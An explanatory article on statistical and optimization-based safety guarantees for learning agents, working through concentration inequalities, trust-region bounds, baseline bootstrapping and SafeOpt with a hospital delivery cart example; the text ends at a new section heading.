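# Statistical Safety Guarantees for Learning Agents: Error Bounds, Variance Bounds and Their Reach in Practice

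## What a statistical safety guarantee says

A statistical safety guarantee is a bound, computed from data, on how poorly a learned policy can perform or how often it can break a safety rule, with a stated probability that the bound is false. Most of the theory belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts repeatedly in some environment) adjusts its decisions based on the rewards that follow them. Researchers have proposed such agents for setting insulin doses, driving cars and ranking search results. In these uses, a bad policy does damage before people find out that it is bad, and no finite amount of data can show that a policy will never cause harm. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) therefore ask for algorithms that preclude undesirable behaviour with high probability.

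### The agent and its runs

Theorists usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action.

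Suppose, for example, that a hospital delivery cart crosses ten stretches of corridor. Each stretch has a person in it with probability 0.1, whatever the cart did before. The cart gets a reward of 1 for driving a stretch fast and 0.5 for driving it slowly. The safety rule forbids driving fast past a person.

A policy determines how the agent chooses an action in each situation, possibly at random. The hospital already uses a baseline policy that drives fast on clear stretches and slowly past people. A learned policy does the same, except that it drives fast 2 out of every 100 times it passes a person. The return is the total reward in one run, and the horizon is the number of steps, here ten. The violation rate is the probability that a run breaks the safety rule. The baseline policy has an expected return of 9.5 and never breaks the rule. The learned policy has an expected return of 9.51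 and a violation rate of about 2.0 percent. A policy that always drives fast has a return of 10 and a violation rate of 65 percent.

Many tasks have no natural end. For these, theorists multiply the reward at step t by γ^(t−1), where the discount factor γ is less than 1, so that distant rewards count for little. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) treats such a task as having an effective horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps, which is ten steps for γ = 0.9. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) likewise cuts off an endless run after a number of steps of that order, which introduces an error that shrinks as the number of steps grows.

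### The general form

In practice nobody knows the probabilities in the corridor. The hospital has a log of n runs, from which it computes an estimate of the expected return and a margin for error. The guarantee then has the form

Pr( true value ≥ estimate − margin ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For a violation rate, the inequality is reversed, so the true rate is at most the estimate plus the margin. The failure probability δ is the probability that the guarantee is false. It is taken over the random data in the log, since the true value is fixed. If the hospital repeated the exercise many times with fresh runs, it would publish a false bound in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions, in the long run. After a single exercise, the bound is either true or false, and we cannot tell which from the calculation. In this literature, a certificate is the computed number together with its δ and its assumptions.

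Thomas and colleagues write the condition more generally as Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ. Here D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, a(D) is the policy it returns, and g is a measure of undesirable behaviour that the user chooses. The condition applies to the algorithm rather than to any one policy, because the policy depends on the data and so is random. In their version for reinforcement learning, g is the baseline policy's expected score minus the new policy's. If a run scores −1 when it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, g ≤ 0 means the new policy's violation rate is no higher than the baseline's. The user has to recognise a violation in a run, but need not know how often any policy causes one.

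### Three different promises

"Safe" can refer to at least three guarantees, and a policy can meet one while violating another. The most common is a lower bound on average return. The cart that always drives fast would pass any test of this kind, since no policy has a higher return. If the rewards omit a harm or penalize it too lightly, a bound on return doesn't protect against it.

A bound on the violation rate addresses the harm directly, but the rate depends on whether violations are counted per run or per step. The cart's learned policy breaks the rule in 2.0 percent of runs but only 0.2 percent of steps. A bound on the rate also allows some violations. At fifty runs a day, a 2 percent rate per run means one fast pass a day on average.

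Other guarantees cover the learning period. Steier surveys "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, under which the algorithm has probability at least 1 − δ of delivering a policy within ε of the best achievable return after a stated number of runs. They don't limit how badly earlier runs can go. A stronger version, uniform-PAC, limits how many runs fall short by more than ε, for every ε at once. This also limits the total regret, though the bad runs can still come first. Regret is how far a policy's expected return falls short of the best achievable.

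Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) aim for a stronger guarantee in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*. They define a learning algorithm for search rankings as safe if its average reward is at least the baseline policy's at every round. Their algorithm replaces the policy in use only when the lower bound on the new policy's reward exceeds the upper bound on the old one's. They prove a weaker result than their definition requires, which is that at any given round the algorithm avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, since either bound may fail. At their setting of δ = 0.05, this allows up to a 10 percent chance of error at each round. The union bound can extend the result to all rounds jointly, since the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Over ten rounds that sum reaches 100 percent,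 which makes the bound vacuous, meaning that it is true but excludes nothing. The real joint risk is probably smaller, because successive rounds share most of their data, but the theorem does not establish that.

### Where the margin comes from

The margin comes from a concentration inequality, a theorem that bounds, with a stated probability, how far a sample average can be from the true mean. The commonly used inequalities differ in what the evaluator must know in advance.

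Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, needs independent observations and a known range. For n observations between 0 and 1, in the form that Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, use, the true mean exceeds the sample average by at most

√( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a range of width b the margin is b times as large. The proof rests on Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity reaches k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. It applies this to e^(s × deviation of the sum), where s is a positive number to choose later. Independence splits the mean of that exponential into n factors, and each factor is at most e^(s²/8) for any variable confined to [0, 1]. Choosing the best s gives the formula. The 8 reflects the largest variance that such a variable can have, 1/4, which belongs to a fair coin. Hoeffding's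 margin is therefore the same for a policy that breaks a rule in 2 percent of runs as for one that breaks it in half of them.

The margin grows slowly as δ shrinks, because δ enters through a logarithm. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. Splitting the same δ over 1,000 bounds, so that all of them hold jointly, raises it to 7.0. Halving the margin for the same δ takes four times as many runs.

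Where no range is known, Chebyshev's inequality and its one-sided version, Cantelli's, need only a finite variance σ². They apply Markov's inequality to the square of the deviation instead of an exponential. Cantelli's margin is

σ √( (1−δ) / (δn) ),

and the two-sided margin from Chebyshev is σ/√(δn). Without the exponential, δ sits under the root with no logarithm to soften it. At δ = 0.05 Cantelli's margin is 4.4 times σ/√n. At one in a million it is 1,000 times. The evaluator must also know σ, or an upper limit for it, and a sample can show a deceptively small variance when the rare disastrous run has not yet occurred.

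Maurer and Pontil use the variance that the evaluator has measured. They start from Bennett's inequality, which for observations in [0, 1] gives the margin √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n). This is tight when the variance is small, but it contains the unknown σ². So they prove a second inequality: the true standard deviation exceeds the measured one by at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n−1)), again with probability at least 1 − δ. Each of the two statements gets half of the failure probability, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(2/δ), and substituting one into the other yields the empirical Bernstein margin

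√( 2Vₙ ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)),

where Vₙ is the sample variance. The odd constant 7/3 is the 1/3 from Bennett's inequality plus 2 for the uncertainty about the variance. That second term shrinks like 1/n, so it soon becomes small in a large sample. In a small one it dominates: at δ = 0.05 and nine runs it exceeds 1 by itself, and the bound is vacuous.

### Twenty violations in a thousand runs

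Suppose the hospital runs the learned policy 1,000 times, independently, and counts 20 violations. The estimated violation rate is 2 percent, and δ is 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.87 percentage points, for an upper bound of 5.87 percent. With a sample variance of 0.0196, the empirical Bernstein bound adds two terms, 1.20 and 0.86 points, for an upper bound of 4.06 percent.

When each run has only two outcomes, the evaluator can get a tighter bound, because the violation rate p determines the whole distribution of the violation count. The exact binomial bound is 2.89 percent, the rate at which 20 or fewer violations in 1,000 runs would have a probability of 5 percent. Cantelli's inequality also gives a tighter bound in this case, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1−p) and the evaluator can solve for p.

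| Upper bound on the violation rate, δ = 0.05 | 2 in 100 runs | 20 in 1,000 runs | 0 in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 14.2% | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Cantelli, with variance p(1−p) | 19.2% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 14.5% | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Exact binomial | 6.2% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The four methods in each column use the same runs, so a looser bound reflects the method and not the policy. The exact method does not apply to returns, which take many values in unknown proportions, so they still require the looser inequalities.

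Jiang and Li remark that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that people use normal approximations instead, which treat the sample average as if it followed a bell curve. For the cart, this gives an upper bound of 2.7 percent, below the exact bound. The approximation improves as n grows, but at any particular n the probability that the bound fails may exceed δ. If no violations are observed, it gives an upper bound of zero, even though a finite sample cannot rule out violations.

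A separate bound applies when no violations have occurred. If the violation rate is p, the chance of n runs without a violation is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to δ = 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations on more than 30 patients without a death. For other values of δ, the numerator is ln(1/δ), which is about 4.6 at δ = 0.01. To certify a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 at δ = 0.05, the hospital needs about 30,000 runs without a violation. It would need 86,000 with the empirical Bernstein bound and about 150 million with Hoeffding's. If one violation occurs, the exact requirement rises to about 47,000 runs.

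But an upper bound can mislead people who use it as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety practice, notes that the rule of three can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. A new policy with 300 clean runs gets a bound of 1 percent and an old one with 30,000 gets 0.01 percent, even if the new one is safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues from a Bayesian view that deliberately conservative bounds can backfire in later decisions, and that analysts should put what they already know into a prior distribution and report the full posterior. This objection is fair where decisions weigh costs against risks, but the result then depends on the prior. After 1,000 clean runs, two standard "noninformative" priors give 95 percent upper limits of about 0.30 and 0.19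 percent.

### What δ leaves out

Every bound above needs some of the following: independent runs, a known range or a finite variance, a fixed policy, the same distribution in deployment as in the data, and a correct measure of harm.

Independence fails when runs share a cause. If the 1,000 runs came from 100 days, and the ten runs from each day always had the same outcome, the hospital would have only 100 independent observations, and Hoeffding's margin would be 12.2 points instead of 3.9. Some theorems replace independence with exchangeability, the weaker assumption that reordering the cases does not change their joint probability. The range is easy to know for a yes-or-no outcome. But the range can become enormous when the evaluator uses runs collected under one policy, the logging policy, to evaluate another. The evaluator then reweights the runs with importance weights, which are ratios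 of the probabilities that the two policies give to the same actions.

A fixed policy is one that does not depend on the data used to evaluate it. Jiang and Li, whose estimator judges one policy from another policy's log, require this and suggest learning the policy from one part of the data and evaluating it on another. If the same data are used for both, the learning algorithm favours policies that happened to look good in that sample. The algorithm of Jagerman and colleagues updates its new policy on a log of clicks and then computes the policy's bound from the same log, so their proof relies on a bound whose conditions are not met.

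The assumption about use is that there is no distribution shift, meaning that the policy is used in the same conditions that produced the data. During visiting hours, the chance of meeting a person in a stretch of corridor might double to 0.2. The same learned policy would then have a violation rate of 3.9 percent, above the exact bound of 2.9 percent, even though that bound was correctly calculated from 1,000 valid runs.

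Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. The measure of harm can also miss harm that the user did consider. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long when a study reports zero events. If the cart's camera misses half of the fast passes, 20 recorded violations mean about 40 actual ones, and the bound is again too low.

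None of this enters δ. The proof takes the assumptions as premises and computes, within the world they describe, how often an unlucky sample would mislead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made the general point about risk assessment in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), with particle-physics experiments as their case: an assessment gives the probability of a hazard only on condition that its main argument is correct. The total probability that a bound is false is

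δ × Pr(assumptions hold) + Pr(bound false if they fail) × Pr(they fail),

at most, since δ is itself an upper limit. Let δ be 0.001, let there be a 5 percent chance that some assumption fails, and let the bound be false half the time when one does. The total is then 2.6 percent, and cutting δ to one in a million only brings it down to 2.5. More runs of the same kind do not help either. What helps is evidence about the assumptions, and Steier accordingly advises practitioners to check them before invoking any guarantee. The hospital can look for clusters of violations by day and can audit the camera. Whether next year's corridor will resemble this year's is not something the log can settle.

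## Theorems that keep an agent close to behaviour already known to be safe

A hospital that has run its cart under one policy for a year knows a good deal about that policy and little about any other. Several theorems therefore limit how far the agent may depart from behaviour already observed, and use that limit to bound how much worse the new behaviour can be. They measure the departure in different ways, and the choice of measure determines how much the agent can still learn.

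### Small changes to the policy

The oldest results compare the action probabilities of two policies. They use the advantage of an action, which is how much more return the agent expects from taking that action once and then following the old policy than from following the old policy throughout. In every state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by the old policy's action probabilities.

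Kakade and Langford showed in 2002 that the new policy's expected return equals the old one's plus the discounted advantages that the agent collects along the new policy's runs. This identity is exact, but using it requires knowing which states the new policy will visit, and the data come from the old policy. Theorists therefore use a surrogate, which adds up the new policy's advantages over the states that the old policy visits. The surrogate is accurate for very small policy changes but becomes inaccurate when the new policy leads the agent into different states.

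Kakade and Langford bounded this error for an update called conservative policy iteration, in which the agent keeps its old policy but at each step follows a candidate policy with a small probability α. The argument can go as follows. Let an old and a new cart start together and use the same random numbers. They choose the same action at each step with probability at least 1 − α, so the probability that they have parted by step t is at most αt. Until they part they visit the same states, and the surrogate makes no error. Let ε be the candidate's largest expected advantage in any state, in absolute size. The new policy follows the candidate only a fraction α of the time, so its expected advantage in any state is at most αε, and after the carts have parted the surrogate is off by at most 2αε at each step. The expected error at step t is then at most 2α²εt. Weighting this by γ^t and summing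 over all steps gives

true return ≥ surrogate − 2εγα² / (1−γ)².

Because the penalty contains the square of α, halving the step halves the surrogate gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter. A small enough step therefore guarantees an improvement if the candidate has a positive average advantage.

Few practical algorithms mix policies in this way. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any two policies that choose their actions at random. In their version, α is the largest share of probability that the new policy moves from some actions to others in any state, which statisticians call the total variation distance. The symbol ε now stands for the largest advantage of any single action, and the 2 becomes a 4. They then replace α² with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the old policy's average of the logarithm of the ratio between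 its action probabilities and the new ones. It is zero when the two policies agree and is never smaller than the squared total variation distance. This gives

true return ≥ surrogate − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ / (1−γ)².

If the policy does not change, the right-hand side equals the current return. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update therefore produces a series of policies whose returns never fall.

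The cart shows how conservative this bound is. If the learned policy, which drives fast past 2 percent of the people it meets, runs in an endless corridor with γ = 0.9, its expected return is 9.51, compared with 9.5 for the baseline policy. The largest advantage is 0.5, for passing a person fast, and the surrogate gain is 0.01. The total-variation form of the bound subtracts 0.072 from that gain and the KL form subtracts 3.6, so neither guarantees an improvement. Yet the surrogate's actual error is zero, because people appear in the corridor with the same probability whatever the cart does. The theorem has to hold for every environment, including ones where a single odd action changes everything that follows.

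The penalty grows quickly with the horizon. At γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, C is 39,600ε, so the penalty for a KL step of 0.01 is 396ε. By Pinsker's inequality (total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence), such a step moves at most 7.1 percent of the probability in any state. Moving all the probability from the worst action to the best gains at most 2ε, and the discounted visits add up to 100, so the surrogate gain cannot exceed about 14ε.

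| Largest KL divergence, γ = 0.99 | Penalty | Largest possible surrogate gain | Best guaranteed change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 396ε | 14.1ε | −382ε |
| 0.001 | 39.6ε | 4.5ε | −35ε |
| 0.0001 | 4.0ε | 1.4ε | −2.5ε |
| 0.0000128 | 0.51ε | 0.51ε | 0 |
| 0.0000032 | 0.13ε | 0.25ε | +0.13ε |

The theorem can guarantee improvement only for steps below about 0.000013. In general the limit is (1−γ)²/(8γ²), so doubling the horizon cuts the permitted step to roughly a quarter. The limit is this low partly because the derivation uses a loose inequality. Replacing the inequality that Schulman and colleagues use with Pinsker's, which is tighter, halves C and raises the limit to about 0.00005, still 200 times smaller than a step of 0.01.

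Schulman and colleagues accept that this C would make the steps very small. Their working algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate under a fixed limit on the KL divergence. The limit applies to the average divergence over the states the old policy visited, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. TRPO also estimates the advantages from sampled runs, whereas the theorem takes them as known. Because of these changes, the proof does not cover TRPO, although the algorithm tended to improve steadily in simulation.

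The switch from the largest divergence to the average matters most for safety. If a state makes up one in a thousand visits, an average limit of 0.01 allows a divergence of 10 in that state. That is enough for an action the old policy always took there to fall to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Emergencies are rare states, so an agent could unlearn its response to them while staying within the average limit.

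Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, recovered part of the lost theory. They proved a bound that uses the average total variation distance over the old policy's states:

gain in return ≥ surrogate gain − 2γε′ / (1−γ)² × (average total variation distance).

Here ε′ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected advantage. For the cart, ε′ is 0.01 and the average distance is 0.002, because only one stretch in ten has a person in it. The penalty falls to 0.0036, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.0064, compared with a true gain of 0.01. So the average form can be far tighter than the form with the maximum. But a complete change of behaviour in one rare state can make ε′ large, because ε′ is still a maximum over all states.

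From this bound they derived a worst case for the practical trust-region step. The old policy always satisfies the step's constraint and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the best policy within the constraint cannot have a negative one. Only the penalty is left. If u is the limit on the average KL divergence, the return falls by at most

√(2u) γε′ / (1−γ)².

At γ = 0.99 and u = 0.01, the bound is 1,400ε′. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, so the bound is vacuous unless ε′ is below about 0.07. It also limits the loss from only a single update, so a hundred updates, each within its limit, could add up to a hundred such losses.

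Since a bound on return does not cover harms that the rewards omit, Achiam and colleagues also give the agent separate costs, each with a limit on its expected discounted total. If every violation has a cost of 1 and the run is finite and undiscounted, this total is the expected number of violations, which is at least the probability that a run contains a violation. With discounting, later violations count for less, so the total can fall below that probability. For the cart's learned policy, their bound on costs gives at most 0.027 discounted violations per run, and the true value is 0.020.

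They describe an update that would keep every policy within its cost limits and never let the return fall. It subtracts a penalty for divergence from the objective and adds a margin for divergence to each cost. These terms are steep when γ is near 1, so the steps are again too small to be of use, and the algorithm they recommend, constrained policy optimization (CPO), replaces both terms with a trust region. It can then exceed a cost limit d, though by no more than a stated amount:

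expected cost ≤ d + √(2u) γε_C / (1−γ)²,

where ε_C is the counterpart of ε′ for the cost. With γ = 0.99 and u = 0.01, the permitted excess is 1,400ε_C, on a scale where an agent that breaks the rule at every single step scores 100. At γ = 0.9 the excess is 12.7ε_C on a scale of 10. For tasks with long horizons, then, the formal guarantee of near-satisfaction says little at the step sizes that people would want to use, and the case for the algorithm rests on experiments.

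None of these bounds contains a failure probability δ. They treat the advantages and divergences as known, so they are theorems about optimization. A statistical guarantee would need a further margin for the error in estimating those quantities from runs, and keeping that margin small takes many runs. At any horizon, the largest gain that the KL bound of Schulman and colleagues can certify in one step is ε/(8γ), about 0.13ε at γ = 0.99. If ε is 1 and returns range from 0 to 100, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 940,000 runs to measure one policy's return to within that amount at δ = 0.05. The hospital could use better estimators, but it would have to repeat the estimation at every step.

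### Copying the baseline where data are thin

A limit on divergence treats all actions alike, however often they appear in the log. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) makes the limit depend on the data. Its algorithm, SPIBB, works from a fixed log collected by the baseline policy. It counts how often each state-action pair occurs and builds a model of the environment from the observed frequencies. If a pair occurs fewer than N times, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the baseline does. In each state, the new policy may give the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest value in the model.

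In the hospital's log, the baseline never drives fast past a person, so the count for that state-action pair is zero. SPIBB therefore copies the baseline's probability of zero and could not produce the learned policy with its 2 percent of fast passes. If the baseline always takes the same action in each state, every alternative has a count of zero and SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged. SPIBB can improve a policy only where the baseline sometimes varied its actions, so the log covers the alternatives.

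The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states |S| and actions |A|. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is below the baseline's by at most

(4V_max / (1−γ)) × √( (2/N) ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − (estimated gain),

where V_max is a limit on the absolute size of the return. The estimated gain is the new policy's improvement over the baseline within the model. It is never negative, because the baseline is among the policies that SPIBB can choose. If it exceeds the first term, the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

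The proof treats each passage in which the policy copies the baseline as part of one long action. This action begins with a well-observed choice and then follows the baseline until the next free choice. All policies that SPIBB permits behave identically inside these passages, so only the model's errors at well-observed pairs can affect the comparison. If each such error is at most e, the estimated value of any permitted policy is wrong by at most 2eV_max/(1−γ). The comparison involves two policies, which gives the factor of 4. Laroche and colleagues suspect that half this factor would be enough, but they have not proved it. Their proof also requires that the baseline collected the log, because the model has to estimate correctly what happens during the copied passages.

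The factor 2^|S| appears because the theorem requires a good estimate of a whole distribution. After each pair, the environment moves to one of |S| states, and the sum of the model's absolute errors in their probabilities must be small. That sum is twice the model's largest error in the probability of any set of states, such as the probability that the next state is stretch 3, 5 or 8. There are 2^|S| such sets. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each and adds up the failure probabilities with the union bound. The logarithm turns 2^|S| into an extra |S| × 0.69, so the number of examples needed per pair grows in proportion to the number of states instead of with its logarithm.

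Suppose the hospital models its corridor with 20 states (ten stretches, each clear or occupied) and two speeds, with γ = 0.9, and wants to lose at most 0.5 in return at δ = 0.05. Centring the rewards on zero, which does not change how policies compare, gives a V_max of 2.5. If the estimated gain is ignored, N must be about 1.7 million examples of each state-action pair where the policy is to change. Without the factor 2^|S| it would be about 590,000. The horizon has an even larger effect on N. Laroche and colleagues describe the loss as linear in the horizon for a fixed V_max, but V_max usually grows with the horizon too. When it grows in proportion, the N needed for a fixed loss grows with the fourth power of the horizon.

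SPIBB adds to earlier theory by letting the user choose N. The 2016 theorem of Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow requires enough examples of every pair, so one missing pair makes the bound useless. In all the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, that theorem's error term would have been 2, the largest possible difference between two distributions, and its bound would have been vacuous. SPIBB restricts the policy at the rare pairs and can give a guarantee for the rest. The user can also set N far below what the bound requires. Published tests usually do, and those tests show how the algorithm performs but do not test the guarantee.

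The all-or-nothing rule wastes information, since a pair with N − 1 examples permits no change and a pair with N examples permits any change. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the rule with an error budget. For each pair they compute an error e that shrinks with the square root of the count. The new policy π may differ from the baseline π_b as long as, in every state,

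sum over actions of e × |π − π_b| ≤ b,

where b is the budget. A policy can then move a little probability towards a poorly observed action or a lot towards a well-observed one.

Two theorems bound the loss of this algorithm, Soft-SPIBB. The first limits it to bV_max/(1−γ), but only for "advantageous" policies, meaning that in every state the average estimated value of the new policy's actions is at least that of the baseline's. A single policy update meets this condition. In normal use, the algorithm updates repeatedly, each time valuing actions by the latest policy, so the final policy may not be advantageous over the original baseline. The second theorem drops this condition but assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast along a run. The average error at the next step must be at most κ times the current error, for some constant κ below 1/γ. The discounted errors t steps ahead are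 then at most (κγ)^t times the current one, so their sum is finite.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that this assumption fails in very simple environments. Their counterexample has one starting state with a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the log contains 1,000 visits to the starting state and n is 2, each final state has about 500. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so it is about √2 times as large at each final state as at the starting state. An uneven split raises the average error. With n final states, the average error therefore grows by a factor of at least √n, and the assumption fails whenever √n exceeds 1/γ. For two final states, it fails at every γ above 0.707, and most applications use 0.9 or more.

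Forks of this kind are common, such as a corridor that divides or a treatment that may or may not work. When Scholl and colleagues checked the assumption on randomly generated environments, they found no baseline and log that satisfied it for any discount factor above 0.6. The theorem is mathematically correct, and Soft-SPIBB did well in experiments, but the theorem does not cover the algorithm where the assumption fails. Two other works had repeated the claim that Soft-SPIBB is provably safe before Scholl and colleagues reported this problem.

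Scholl and colleagues also found a gap in the theorem about advantageous policies. Its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to values computed from the estimated model, but these values are not averages of independent observations. Scholl and colleagues know of no way to make the inequality apply to them, so they instead average the returns that the agent received after its visits to each state-action pair. Their new algorithm, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, requires the policy to be advantageous according to these averages at every update.

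The corrected proof is short. The difference in return between the two policies is a sum over visited states of the baseline's action values times the change in action probabilities. Each true value equals its estimate plus an error. The part with the estimates cannot be negative, because the policy is advantageous. The part with the errors is at most bG_max in each state, where G_max limits the size of any single return, and the discounted visits sum to 1/(1−γ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is therefore at most

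bG_max / (1−γ)

from every starting state at once. No model of the transitions enters the proof, so the factor 2^|S| disappears.

For the hospital's permitted loss of 0.5, the budget b is 0.02. With 1,000 examples of each speed in some state, the policy may move about 8 percent of its probability from one speed to the other. Moving all of it takes about 148,000 examples of each, compared with 1.7 million under SPIBB. However, the returns in each average must now be independent. Two visits to the same pair in one run share most of what follows, so their returns are not independent. The hospital could count only the first visit in each run, but this would discard data.

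Scholl and colleagues note that the empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil can replace Hoeffding's inequality in the error e. In their tests, both versions still needed very large logs before the policies improved much and the bounds were meaningful.

### Trying only settings near safe ones

Copying the baseline doesn't teach the agent about actions missing from the log. Sometimes an engineer can run new trials but must not run a dangerous one. Suppose the hospital wants to tune the cart's braking strength. Each setting has an unknown score for how well the cart stops, each trial gives that score plus some noise, and a true score below 0 means a dangerous stop. Braking too weakly and braking too hard are both dangerous. The engineer knows one safe setting and wants to find the setting with the highest score.

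*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the algorithm SafeOpt for this problem. The problem is simpler than those above because a trial leaves the environment unchanged, so the algorithm doesn't have to consider later states. SafeOpt relies instead on the assumption that similar settings have similar scores.

A Gaussian process expresses that idea as a probability distribution over functions. The engineer supplies a kernel, a formula for the correlation between the scores at two settings, which normally falls as the settings get further apart. After some trials, the process gives every setting a posterior mean, the best estimate of its score, and a posterior deviation, a measure of the remaining uncertainty. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores, and the deviation is small near settings that the engineer has tried.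 SafeOpt uses the mean minus β deviations as the lower confidence bound and the mean plus β deviations as the upper one.

Suppose scores have a prior mean of 0 and a prior deviation of 1, the noise has a deviation of 0.1, and a single trial has given a score of 2.

| Correlation with the tried setting | Posterior mean | Posterior deviation | Lower bound, β = 2 | Lower bound, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
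| 1 (the same setting) | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 | 1.48 |
| 0.9 | 1.78 | 0.44 | 0.89 | −0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.87 | −0.74 | −3.35 |

A popular variant of SafeOpt allows any setting whose own lower bound clears the threshold. With β = 2 the engineer may try the neighbour at correlation 0.9, and with β = 5 she may not. The original algorithm is stricter. It also requires a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the score can change per unit of distance, and it admits a new setting only if

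(lower bound at a setting already certified) − L × distance ≥ threshold.

If L is 5 points per unit of braking strength, the lower bound of 1.48 certifies everything within 0.30 units of the tried setting.

SafeOpt chooses each new trial from two groups of certified settings. The first group contains settings that could still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as every certified setting's lower bound. The second contains settings that could enlarge the certified set if their score turned out to be as high as their upper bound. SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest interval in either group, updates the Gaussian process with the result and repeats. The certified set thus grows outward from the first safe setting.

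Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and, after a certain number of trials, SafeOpt has found a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best one it can safely reach. That number grows with the number of reachable settings and, roughly, with the inverse square of the tolerance. A single δ covers all the trials together, whereas Jagerman and colleagues' guarantee for search rankings covers one round at a time. The best reachable setting may not be the best overall, because SafeOpt will never cross a band of dangerous settings to find a better one beyond it.

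The theorem requires that the initial settings really are safe, that L is correct, and that the noise averages zero and stays within a known limit. It also depends on β. The posterior deviation describes uncertainty for someone who believes that nature drew the score function at random from the Gaussian process. The theorem instead concerns one fixed, unknown function, and β has to be large enough for that function to lie inside the bounds at all settings and all times. Sui and colleagues take

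β² = 2B + 300 I ln³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the trial, I is the most information that t trials can give about the function, and B is a limit on the squared RKHS norm of the function.

A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is the set of functions that can be built from copies of a kernel. Its norm measures how rough a function is relative to that kernel. If two settings have a correlation of 0.9, a function that equals 1 at both has a norm of at least 1.03. A function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other has a norm of at least 4.5, because it changes sharply between two highly correlated settings. A smooth function therefore allows a small β, while a rough one could drop below the threshold between two trials.

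The original formula makes β very large, about 211 if B is 10, I is only 1, t is 10 and δ is 0.05. The lower bound at the tried setting in the table would then be −19, and the engineer would have to repeat that setting hundreds of times before she could try a neighbour. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they know of instead uses a convenient constant, such as 2, 3 or 4. Using a constant voids the guarantee, and in their simulations it led to unsafe trials. They recommend newer formulas that compute β from the data collected so far. These often give bounds not much wider than the constants do, and the theorem still applies.

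But the newer formulas also contain the norm, which nobody can measure. Any finite set of scores gives only a lower limit on the norm, as the two settings above do, and the guarantee needs an upper limit. Fiedler and colleagues went through the many mathematical ways of expressing the norm, such as a kind of energy that weights rapid variation heavily, and found none that turns an engineer's realistic knowledge into a number, except in trivial cases. If the engineer guesses too low, the bounds can fail, and if she guesses too high, they become so wide that the algorithm cannot leave its starting point. Tuning the guess on the real system would require the unsafe trials that the method is meant to prevent. The kernel causes a similar difficulty, since a function can lie outside the space if the user misjudges the distance over which scores stay correlated.

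SafeOpt is limited in practice by the number of settings, because it works on a finite list of them. A grid with 100 values for each of five controls has ten billion entries. Variants for many dimensions exist, but some have only heuristic safety guarantees.

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, removes the norm from the safety rule and relies only on the Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. Engineers can interpret these more easily than the norm, since they are the maximum slope and the maximum measurement error. But engineers still have to know the maximum slope before the first trial, because estimating it would take trials that must themselves be safe.

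## Theorems about unseen tasks and about choosing among candidate policies

The theorems in the last section relate a new policy to behaviour already observed in one environment. A manufacturer that sells the cart to many hospitals needs to know how a finished policy will perform in a building where nobody has tried it. The simplest certificate for this treats the policy as a black box.

### Testing a finished policy on fresh environments

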